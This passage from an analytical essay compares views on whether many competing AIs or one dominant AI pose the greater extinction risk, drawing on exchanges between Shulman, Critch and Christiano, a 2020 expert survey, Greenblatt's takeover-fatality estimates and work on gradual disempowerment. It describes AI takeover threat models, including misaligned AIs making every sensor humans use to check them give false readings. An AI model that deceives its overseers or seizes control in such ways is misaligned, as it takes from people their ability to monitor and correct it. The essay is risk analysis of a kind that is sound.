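Shulman moved the discussion from companies to governments. He put the United States economy in 2021 at more than $20 trillion, the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion. He put the world economy at more than $130 trillion, which would give the US-led bloc and China together only about 42% of it. But that total appears to be adjusted for price differences between countries, and the national figures are not. At market exchange rates, world output was roughly $85 trillion, so the two blocs produced over 60% of it. Shulman noted that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

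His argument starts with AI advisers that are honest enough not to lie to their own governments about a coming extermination. The advisers tell leaders that unregulated AI could kill them along with everyone else. At home, they help a government detect and stop any company or AI that tries to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown and are few enough to reach a deal. They can give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of smaller countries.

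Governments have often failed to cooperate on shared dangers such as climate change. Shulman thought imminent extinction would be more like nuclear war, which the great powers have so far avoided. A leader who cuts emissions bears the cost now for benefits that go mostly to other people and later generations, whereas a leader who prevents extinction saves his own life. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction.

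The comparison with nuclear war works best if the danger is as obvious as a missile attack. If it appears gradually, like the loss of farmland, leaders may disagree about how much time they have left. Shulman's advisers would have to give warnings that are accurate as well as honest.

Another commenter's example helps show why the number of powers matters. The commenter imagined two AIs that each gave 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and supposed that the only stable outcome was a ruthless competition that made the Earth uninhabitable, even though both AIs were mostly aligned.

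Whether this happens depends on how much of the damage each AI causes. Suppose there are n such AIs, and each can either hold back or grab resources. Grabbing raises an AI's score for resources from 0 to 1, but it also causes 1/n of the damage that would make the Earth uninhabitable. With the weights above, grabbing pays if

0.1 > 0.9/n

which is true only when n is greater than 9. With five AIs, grabbing brings 0.1 and costs 0.18, so all of them hold back. With twenty, it brings 0.1 and costs 0.045, so all of them grab, and each ends up with a total score of 0.1 instead of 0.9. Two AIs would both hold back, so the original example needs some further reason for them to compete, such as a fear that the other will strike first.

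The commenter also doubted the example. An AI trained to act in ways people would approve of shouldn't choose an outcome that kills them. AIs that were bad at bargaining might also attack each other early on, leaving one in charge. If that AI mostly shared human values, one dominant AI would be safer than two competing ones.

Shulman acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI let small companies and countries match the great powers, either in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could prevent it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a later LessWrong post, addresses this worry and concludes that humanity could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligences. On this view, the danger of a multipolar outcome depends heavily on the number of actors in control.

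### Two replies to Shulman

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race each other to give up control of their technology. Critch put at least a 10% chance on such a race ending in human extinction this century, more than three times his highest estimate for a unipolar takeover. Shulman gave no percentage, but said the two countries might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

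Another commenter described a version of Critch's flash war in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs they wrongly believe are very good at making them. The AIs are trying to help, but they are bad at bargaining. They believe that automatic retaliation is the best strategy and won't end in catastrophe, and they persuade their leaders of this. The war ends in extinction or in a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

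Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent AIs. He would expect an AI good enough to take charge of nuclear weapons to be reasonably good at forecasting a nuclear war. Bargaining could still break down and destroy both sides, but the AIs should have warned their leaders of this risk.

The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see an AI do better than people at many other tasks and assume that it was also better at this one, and competition would encourage them to use it before anyone had tested it properly. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if they could take back control, they might not want to in the middle of a war, when a pause could mean defeat. And if they did judge the AIs correctly, it might be only because researchers had already worked out how to test AIs for cooperation. This is a strong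 reply to Shulman because it applies even if no AI lies or wants power, though it assumes that AIs would be far worse at bargaining and forecasting than at the other work that led leaders to trust them.

Critch replied to Shulman with a scenario about cultural drift. Two cultures, A and B, both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares mostly about efficiency and power. The change is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to negotiate over it. The subculture makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, so B lets a similar one develop to keep up. Power passes to people who don't much care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control as well, perhaps willingly.

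In this version, Critch specified that the AIs are aligned with their users, but the users' own aims are incompatible with human survival. If this could happen, intent alignment would not be enough to prevent extinction.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about others can also invest for the future, and looking after everyone would take only a small part of their wealth. Critch answered that B could often gain influence most easily by copying A's subculture or investing in it. Such groups would then multiply, and they would cooperate with one another more easily than whole cultures would, because they all wanted the same simple thing. He connected this with Dai's suggestion that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed ones.

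Christiano tested the idea on two widget industries, one American and one Chinese. If they shared their discoveries freely, widget-making might outgrow the rest of both economies. But an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. The surviving companies would sell their discoveries for as much as they could get, which would also benefit the United States. Christiano asked for a concrete example in which the producers cooperated against the countries they came from. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the parts of a company best at making such deals would gradually take it over.

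This is a weak point in Critch's case. Cheaper trade between two monopolies could be good for their owners and for everyone else. He needed an example in which the deals harmed the people the companies were acting for and those people couldn't tell. His story of the subculture depends less on such deals, because its members would willingly accept the harm.

### Whether AIs could arrange the deals themselves

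Several commenters thought aligned AIs could solve the coordination problem for their owners. One asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't tell its board where the race was leading, propose a deal that would leave every company better off, and take it to the other companies. Many of their AIs would be looking for the same kind of deal.

Kosoy took the idea further. In her reconstruction of Critch's argument, every company has to trade some alignment for capability, and uncooperative AIs keep giving up alignment to gain capability, while cooperative ones agree not to. She pointed out that people could ask the early, uncooperative AIs to design cooperative ones. An AI would even have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research, but thought it plausible that solving intent alignment would be enough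 to solve cooperation too.

All of this depends on timing. In Critch's story, boards remove their AIs' freedom to slow down before anyone has negotiated a deal. An AI that could design an excellent treaty wouldn't help if it arrived after the companies had become too powerful to stop, or if its owners wouldn't let it spend time on talks. Shulman also thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. Aligned AIs could do little about those, because they wouldn't exist yet.

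### Whether constant vigilance could work

One commenter thought the real disagreement might be over how hard it is to check and correct an AI. An AI that slowly drifted off course would be only slightly misaligned if a small team could do this in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if it took a large part of the effort spent training the AI. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AIs grew more capable. Critch seemed to expect them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for companies that wanted to survive.

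These expectations lead to different remedies. If checks stay easy, people might manage imperfect AIs indefinitely with good institutions, constant close monitoring and less competitive pressure. If checks become too hard, reducing that pressure only gives people more time, and they still have to fix the AIs' aims.

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a story he had written in which vigilance fails. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is set in a world where, compared with what he expected, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, so it wasn't his central forecast.

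Outer alignment, as he used the term, is the problem of finding a training objective that accurately reflects what people want. As in the gradual failure Christiano described in 2019, the AIs pursue what people can measure, and better measures help only for a while. In this story, AIs do a growing share of all the work, until they can make every sensor that people use to check on them give false readings. Nobody can then tell whether the world is going well or only appears to be. By this stage humans are dead or have lost all power, so the story also covers outcomes in which humans survive.

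In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained more fully why people lose track of what is happening. Large numbers of fast-thinking AIs that have seen far more data about their field than any human can make the world very hard for people to follow. At present, people usually have to understand a field quite well before they can put an AI to work in it, but Christiano pointed out that AIs may take over that task as well.

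Christiano's story resembles the Production Web in having many AIs, a booming economy and no single villain. A reader asked whether the alignment failure belonged to the individual machines or to the system as a whole. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned, and that none was trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interacted. The story therefore describes a multipolar catastrophe but does not support the claim that aligned AIs would cause one.

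The speed of AI progress affects how likely such stories are. The commenter who suggested the disagreement about vigilance pointed out that in a slow story, people have to ignore the danger for a long time despite chances to shut the machines down. They saw no exact precedent for such a large and persistent mistake, though the response to Covid and the years before the Second World War came fairly close. Slow progress should therefore reduce the danger from many AIs, but it should reduce the danger from a single AI far more, since people would have time to catch it. The commenter concluded that if progress was slow enough, many AIs would be the main source of risk, even though slow progress made everyone safer.

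### What they agreed on

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought the Production Web and Christiano's story were much alike. He thought both stories required failures of alignment and coordination, and that neither would be very plausible if people fixed either failure. Critch agreed and described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano replied that he and Critch broadly agreed. Critch also accepted that better alignment methods would help whenever companies deployed their AIs, and Christiano accepted that an aligned AI would not automatically be good at bargaining.

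Christiano and Shulman did not claim that the danger had to come from one AI, either. Shulman thought it quite possible that software from several companies or countries would take part in a rebellion. He saw competition as the main reason people would give badly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought reasonably effective intent alignment would remove most of the risk, whether there was one AI or many.

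What remained in dispute was how dangerous many AIs would be if they were aligned. Let a be the chance that the AIs in a multipolar outcome are intent-aligned. With M for a multipolar outcome and E for extinction, as before,

P(E|M) = a × P(E|M, aligned) + (1 − a) × P(E|M, misaligned)

Suppose that a is 0.7 and that misaligned AIs would kill everyone half the time. Someone who shares Shulman's view might put the chance of extinction with aligned AIs at 0.02, which makes P(E|M) about 0.16. Someone closer to Critch might put it at 0.2, which makes P(E|M) 0.29. These numbers are invented, but on either set both would have reason to value alignment research, because raising a to 0.8 would cut P(E|M) by about 0.05 on Shulman's view and 0.03 on Critch's. On Critch's view, though, nearly half of the original risk comes from aligned AIs, and work on cooperation is the way to reduce that part.

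Critch thought an extra researcher would do more good working on cooperation than on alignment, because large technology companies were already trying to make their AIs do what they wanted. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to stop. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that customers might be satisfied with AIs that only appeared to do a good job. He also supported work on cooperation, but thought improving how existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than Critch's preferred research on how AIs interact. Critch thought technical inventions could also help people cooperate, and gave blockchains as a modest example.

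Christiano also thought Critch had contradicted himself. Critch had argued earlier that companies care so much about reliability that it largely determines when they release a technology, but the companies in his story adopt less reliable AIs to get ahead. Critch answered that an AI only has to be reliable enough to serve its users' interests, which is a much lower standard than being safe for humanity. They left this question open, partly because confidentiality agreements covered much of what people knew about companies' plans.

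## 2021 to 2026: the probabilities put on each route to extinction

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that, a few months before Critch and Shulman's exchange, specialists were just as divided as those two over which dangers were greatest. The survey went out in August 2020 to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, either independently or at places such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five (56%) replied.

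Clarke and colleagues asked these researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that happened. A sixth option covered everything else.

| Scenario | What happens | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AIs that learned in training to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. | 16% |
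| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what people can measure, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. | 18% |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI. | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war. | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else. | 25% |

The second and third scenarios are the two failures Christiano described in 2019. The averages add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because Clarke and colleagues told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The medians were lower, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other".

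### How much the researchers disagreed

The five scenarios received similar average probabilities, but few respondents thought they were equally likely. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

Clarke and colleagues also measured how far a typical answer was from the average. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the distance would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, roughly a third to two-thirds of the way to complete polarisation. Individual respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is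 about the odds of a fair die.

The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AIs take control of the future. Specialists therefore still worried about AI takeover but also saw many other ways for things to go wrong. The superintelligence scenario seemed less likely to 69% of respondents than it had when they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that some of them may still have believed in a fast takeoff but expected a different catastrophe first.

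Critch published the Production Web seven months after the survey went out, so the survey had no category for it. A respondent who already feared something similar could have put it under easy-to-measure goals or "other". Most of the scenarios respondents described under "other" had never been published, and at least a few were variations on the survey's first three scenarios.

### What the survey can't show

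Only the superintelligence scenario is clearly unipolar. Christiano's two failure scenarios involve many AIs, and their averages add up to 34%, about twice the average for the superintelligence scenario. Whether the multipolar total is larger overall depends on how the remaining scenarios are classified. Misuse could leave one group or several in charge, and "other" is unspecified. If both were counted as unipolar and war as multipolar, the unipolar total would be slightly larger.

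The survey was about existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Everyone might survive the scenario with easy-to-measure goals, for example. If, for illustration, humans died out in every superintelligence catastrophe but in only a third of those Christiano described, the single AI would account for 16 points of extinction risk and the many AIs for about 11, which reverses the order.

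The definition of an AI catastrophe was wider still, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. This included a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it never gets near its potential. A reader noticed that a nuclear war in 2050 might count if nobody had built an aligned AI that could have prevented it. One survey author replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. Some respondents may therefore have counted catastrophes that AI could have prevented as well as those it caused.

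The scenarios also overlap. The questionnaire tried to separate them with exclusions. For example, the scenario about easy-to-measure goals excluded any case in which one of the other two AI takeovers also occurred. But influence-seeking AIs could provoke a war between humans, and a war could give such AIs a chance to take over. Clarke later listed this overlap among his reasons for not reading much into the exact figures.

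Even perfectly separate categories would give only each scenario's share of the total risk. To get from shares to conditional risks, one also needs the probability of each outcome. Take 16% as the unipolar share and 34% as the multipolar share, leave the other categories aside, and write C for existential catastrophe. Then

P(C|U) / P(C|M) = (16/34) × P(M)/P(U)

A unipolar outcome is about half as dangerous as a multipolar one if its probability is 0.5, equally dangerous if it is 0.32, and more than four times as dangerous if it is 0.1. Two respondents could therefore have given identical answers and still disagreed about whether humanity would be safer with one dominant AI or with many.

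In 2023 a reader used the figures to set research priorities. He matched each scenario to a field of research and concluded that cooperation was about half as important as the harder parts of alignment. Clarke objected that no field matches a single scenario, since some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader answered that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nobody has better ones. That was a reasonable defence of using the survey to estimate the size of the risks, but his conclusion also depended on how much each kind of research would reduce them, which the survey didn't cover.

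Some other well-known estimates don't separate the routes. Clarke noted that the larger surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 asked about the overall chance of very bad outcomes but not in detail about how they would happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he meant his 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI to cover both unipolar and multipolar takeovers.

### Critch's figures in 2021 and 2024

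Critch has twice given a separate probability for each route, which is unusual. In his 2021 exchange with Shulman, he put at least 10% on extinction through a race between cultures to give up control of their technology, and at most about 3% on a unipolar takeover of the world.

He described these as prices in a prediction market. He would buy a bet on the race at 10% and sell a bet on the takeover at 3%, so he put the race at 10% or more and the takeover at 3% or less. The 3% covers any unipolar takeover, including one that leaves people alive, so his figure for extinction by that route can't have been higher. He said both numbers had fallen significantly in about three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun pressing for regulation.

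By October 2024 he was much more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He divided the other 85% between losing control of one of the first few AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most of the intellectual work that people do) and a later process in which machines gradually replace humans throughout industry.

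| | Probability of extinction | When most of the risk falls | When the last people die in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of an early AGI | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| Gradual industrial replacement | 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

The third column refers to the time when extinction becomes unavoidable. The table's figure of 40 points matches Critch's post on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but he quoted the post with 44 in the LessWrong comments. The 40 fits his other figures, since he put the industrial route at 50% and placed 80% of its risk in that decade. He was probably quoting an earlier version that he then corrected. The 44 would be right if he had once put the industrial route at 55%, but it may have been a slip.

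The 50% is easy to misread. It is the chance, as seen from 2024, that humanity gets past the first danger and then dies of the second. Humanity has a 65% chance of getting past the first, so the chance of industrial extinction for a world that does so is

0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

If Critch's 50% had applied only to worlds that survived the first danger, his total would have been 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.50, or about 68%, instead of the 85% he gave.

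People would have years to notice what was happening, so a figure as high as 77% needs a strong justification. Critch's is successionism. He expected between 1% and 10% of humans to knowingly accept the process and gain power from it until machines replaced them too. These people could work together even if their motives differed. Some would care more about their own goals or their group's than about humanity, some would think humanity deserved to go, and others would see AIs as humanity's children.

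One commenter replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter thought the hard part would be getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on how to prevent it, and that a gradual process would leave years in which AI could help with both. This is a serious objection to the 77%, although Critch could answer that the opponents might agree only after the machine economy had become too strong to stop. Critch argued that the process might continue, but gave no calculation that leads to 50% rather than, say, 20%.

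Another commenter doubted that the gradual process would have time to finish, because technology advanced enough to replace people throughout industry could also kill everyone quickly, whether someone used it deliberately or by accident. Critch partly agreed. He thought loss of control was the most likely cause if everyone was dead by 2035, but his forecast ran to 2050.

Critch changed the categories between 2021 and 2024, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The 2021 race between cultures was to end in involuntary extinction, while the 2024 industrial process has the consent of at least a small fraction of people. People could also lose control of an early AGI without any one AI becoming dominant, so the rise from 3% to 35% doesn't mean that Critch had come to think a single dominant AI was more than ten times as likely to kill everyone.

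Critch put more of the total risk on the multipolar side, though the exact unipolar figure is less clear. He gave a probability of 50% to the industrial route, which he called multipolar, and 35% to the route in which an AI escapes. Even if the escaped AI always dominated the world by the time extinction became unavoidable, unipolar outcomes would contribute only 35%. The ranking could change only if enough of the AIs on the industrial route merged into one agent before that point.

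He gave no figure for how often people would lose control of an AGI and survive, so nobody can tell from his numbers which outcome he thought deadlier. He also gave no separate figure for war, which he counted among the possible causes of death on the industrial route. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he had suggested that a flash war might be more likely than a slow one to cause extinction, because a slow war leaves more time for someone to make peace. But he could also imagine a slow world war in which both sides reluctantly built ever deadlier robots until nobody was left.

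### How many people would die after a takeover

Many people who forecast an AI takeover don't say how many humans would survive it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance that the takeover caused human extinction within 300 years. He expected it to kill about half of the people then alive. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

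Greenblatt worried most about industrial expansion, in which AIs that didn't care about people might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But he thought keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. Like Christiano in his reply to Soares, he concluded that even a very slight wish to spare humans might be enough for AIs to keep them alive.

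He put the chance of at least a slight wish at 85%. The AIs might care a little themselves, or they might expect a reward from someone else who cared, such as an alien civilisation they later met. He gave a 20% chance that a slight wish would fail to save people anyway. The chance that it exists and works is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounded to 70%. He raised this a little because some AIs might care a lot about humans and others might not want to expand quickly. That left about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

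| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including earlier failed attempts | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction |

Together these come to about 23%, close to his overall 25%. He expected about 35% of people to die in the cases without extinction, so the expected fraction of people who die is

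0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt didn't give separate figures for one AI and for many, but several of his points bear on the difference. A slight wish to spare humans could fail to protect them if AIs that can't coordinate are in an industrial race, and any AI that spared humans would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. If some AIs want to expand quickly, the others can prevent it only by reaching an agreement or by fighting. And the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic. These points suggest that a takeover by many uncoordinated AIs would be deadlier than a takeover by one. But he also thought AIs that needed human allies for a while might have reason to kill fewer people, and AIs with rivals seem more likely to need allies.

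The 85% was the most disputed number. A reader of Redwood's blog couldn't honestly go above 10% to 15%. He argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place. With 15% in place of 85%, the same multiplication gives

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12

and industrial expansion would probably kill most people. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends mainly on a guess about the motives of AIs that nobody has built.

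In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader argued that caring a little about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches. Similarly, an AI might care about the Earth and still prefer the extra galaxy it could reach by not waiting. Greenblatt answered that he meant enough concern to give up a billionth of one's resources, which he considered quite natural. He thought even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics replied that people behave this way because they are bad at thinking about very large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't be.

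The reader also pointed out that an AI's slight wishes might be the wrong ones. It might want to fill the Earth with intelligent life, or to make the Earth's economy grow, in ways that killed the people already there. Greenblatt replied that such an AI could still keep people alive somewhere else using few resources. That would prevent extinction, but the survivors could be living in a shelter on a ruined planet.

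Other guesses differ in both size and what they measure. A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%, whereas Greenblatt's 50% was an estimate of the average fraction of people who die. Someone else expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover, but grouped extinction with cases in which a tiny number of humans live on as if in a zoo, so there is no separate figure for extinction.

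Greenblatt and Critch can't both be right about how deadly it would be to lose control of AI. If a takeover leads to extinction only 25% of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, the risk of extinction from a takeover can't exceed 25%, but Critch puts the risk from loss of control at 35%. For his figure to be right, losing control would have to cause extinction at least 35% of the time, and much more often if he thought people had a fair chance of keeping control.

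Their disagreement about the industrial route is harder to measure. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the deals. The companies in the Production Web gain much of their power this way, so his 25% doesn't cover much of what Critch feared most.

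## 2025 to 2026: gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

AIs that gain power by trading with people, as the companies in the Production Web do, never have to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen across a whole society. Jan Kulveit is an AI safety researcher in Prague, and his co-author David Krueger had written the ARCHES agenda with Critch. Kulveit and his co-authors concluded that even if AI improved in small steps and no AI plotted against its makers, humans could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture.

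### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because institutions need their work. An employer that treats its staff badly enough loses them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

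AI could weaken people's influence over institutions. Once machines can do the work, an institution loses little when people refuse to do it. Deliberate pressure then weakens too, since a boycott by people with no income costs a company almost nothing. AIs may also be better than people at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as keeping customers hooked on a product.

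The state shows how the process could work:

| What the state needs from people | How this protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on their wages | The government gains when people are healthy, educated and employed. | Most revenue comes from automated companies. |
| Their work as officials | Officials can delay, question or leak bad orders. | Software carries out orders immediately. |
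| Their service as soldiers and police | They may refuse to attack their fellow citizens. | Machines and automated surveillance do the job without them. |

This could happen without any government wanting it. A finance ministry may find that data centres bring in more revenue than schools, and a country whose rivals have automated their armies may feel it has to do the same. Elections could continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring voters, and voters would find it harder to understand what the government was doing.

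Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments need less from their citizens and have often been less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil, and it has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive losing some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them, although Norway still needs people to run its oil industry, ministries and army.

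If only one institution drifted away from what people want, people could use the others to correct it. When companies pollute a river, voters can demand a law against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift in one makes the others harder to correct. Companies can spend their profits on changing the law, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to resist. If AIs produce most of the culture people read and watch, they also influence which losses people notice and what people think is worth defending.

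A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of these links. Suppose the economy, the state and culture would each drift by one unit alone, and each also picks up a fraction c of the drift in each of the other two. The drift x in each system is then

x = 1 + 2cx, which gives x = 1/(1 − 2c)

If c is 0.1, each system drifts by only 1.25 units. If c is 0.4, each drifts by 5, and if c reaches 0.5, the drift never settles. Economic power has always affected politics and culture, but the drift keeps growing only if those effects are strong enough to overwhelm people's attempts to correct it. Nobody has measured how strong they would be.

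### What the argument says about extinction and alignment

Kulveit and colleagues' main claim is about permanent loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe in itself. They make a weaker claim about extinction, that disempowerment could plausibly lead to it because people who control no resources may be unable to feed or protect themselves. The later peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also leaves open whether anyone dies.

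Powerlessness does not always lead to extinction. Chimpanzees have no say in what people do with their forests and have lost much of their range, but they still exist. For humans to die out, something else has to happen, such as machines using up the land where people grow food. A person could therefore think gradual disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely.

Kulveit and colleagues also hold that aligning individual AIs with the people who use them is not enough to prevent disempowerment. An AI that does exactly what a company wants makes the company better at pursuing its goals, whether or not they are good for everyone else. An AI that faithfully serves a government can help it govern without its citizens' cooperation.

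*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a slightly different claim, that AI could lead to human disempowerment and extinction even if people prevented AIs from seeking power and scheming. But an AI that does neither can still be misaligned, for example by pursuing a poor measure of what its owner wants. So someone could accept the profile's claim and still think, as Christiano and Shulman did in 2021, that real intent alignment would remove most of the extinction risk.

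### Whether aligned AIs would protect people

An obvious reply is that aligned AIs would foresee the danger, warn their owners and help them prevent it, just as Christiano thought an aligned chief executive would warn its board. Kulveit and colleagues see some promise in this, and suggest developing AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests faithfully and still keep up with automated competitors. But they regard such measures as stopgaps.

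A warning helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. Suppose an honest AI tells a translator that she will soon lose her job, that her government will then need her less, and that the best solution is for all countries to automate more slowly. She understands the problem, but she has only one vote. Her AI could find others who want the same thing and help them organise, which would be a real advantage. But it would have to compete with AIs serving people who gain from automation, and those people could probably afford more of them.

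The reply gives more reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a loss of influence. As Shulman argued, a few powerful governments would have good reason to stop a process that was about to kill their leaders. They would have much less reason to stop one that left them in charge and everyone else powerless. Aligned AIs could therefore make extinction unlikely without saving most people from permanent disempowerment.

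A commenter on Critch's 2024 post doubted that even this much protection would last. The commenter argued that the main advantage of machines is that people can make more of them very quickly, so anything done specifically for humans soon becomes a tiny part of the world. Intent alignment would then protect people only if it directed a significant fraction of what machines did. For instance, a well-aligned household AI would be little use to a family if almost all other machines were working for someone else.

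### Whether taxes and property could keep people alive

Supporting everyone might be cheap. If an economy of $100 trillion a year grew 100-fold, a 1% tax would raise $100 trillion, or $10,000 a year for each of ten billion people. People could also live on investments in the companies that replaced them. On this view, losing a job would be no worse than retiring early.

The calculation assumes that prices stay roughly the same. If machines competed with people for land and energy, $10,000 might no longer buy enough food. But a government that wanted to keep people alive could set aside farmland or link the payments to the cost of living. It would be harder to ensure that the government went on wanting to keep people alive.

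Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI to support people and keep them involved in the economy, but they expect this to work only for a time. They argue that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People who once had many possible employers would depend on the government as their one source of income, just as the government came to depend less on them. If the government also gradually stopped serving their interests, they would have nothing to fall back on.

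Governments support retired people, who no longer work, partly because retired people can vote and many have children who work. Most workers also expect to retire one day, which gives them a selfish reason to keep pensions safe. No AI expects to become human, so AIs that replaced those workers would have no similar reason to support people.

Private property has a related weakness. Shares entitle people to profits only while courts enforce the claim, and many people own no shares. Hanson hoped that AIs would respect human property because they needed the same law themselves, but Katja Grace pointed out that they could agree on an exception for humans.

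A better answer might be to build the protection into the AIs that enforce the law. If people trained those AIs to put human property and basic needs above any later order, the protection wouldn't depend on human labour. Developers would have to solve alignment well enough to make the rule reliable and preserve it in every later version of the software. The rule would also have to bind future governments, which could be dangerous if it contained a mistake. Still, people could lose their economic usefulness without losing legal protection, provided they act while they still have power.

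### Whether something faster would happen first

If AIs become capable enough to run the economy and some are misaligned, they may take over long before gradual disempowerment has gone very far. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this possibility, since they present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to a sudden takeover and don't claim that a takeover is impossible. But if a takeover usually comes first, gradual disempowerment contributes less to the total risk.

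The objection to Critch's 2024 forecast was that technology able to replace human industry could also kill everyone quickly. This objection applies even if nobody loses control of AI, because such technology might make attack much easier than defence. Critch replied that his forecast ran to 2050.

His answer extends the period but doesn't explain why nothing faster would happen during it. Suppose the gradual process takes 15 years and that, in each of those years, there is a 2% chance of a faster extinction. The chance that the gradual process has time to finish is

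0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74

If the annual chance is 10%, this falls to about 0.21. Critch's 50% estimate for gradual extinction therefore requires the risk from faster causes to stay fairly low for many years, even as the technology becomes more powerful.

The objection has less effect on the comparison between one dominant AI and many competing ones. If a group uses an engineered virus to kill everyone while power is divided among many AIs, the extinction still counts as multipolar. The faster cause removes some of the risk from gradual disempowerment but adds at least as much back to the multipolar total. The objection changes the ranking only if the faster event is a takeover by a single AI. Gradual loss of influence could also make a quick disaster more likely, because people who no longer run laboratories, armies or power stations have fewer chances to prevent one.

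In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales deals with the timing problem by stating his assumptions at the start. He assumes that nobody dominates the world in the coming decades, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent has an insatiable aim of the kind that worried Bostrom. He then asks whether several harms from AI could combine into an existential catastrophe. For example, disinformation could weaken trust in democratic politics while automation lowered wages and AI helped more groups make biological weapons.

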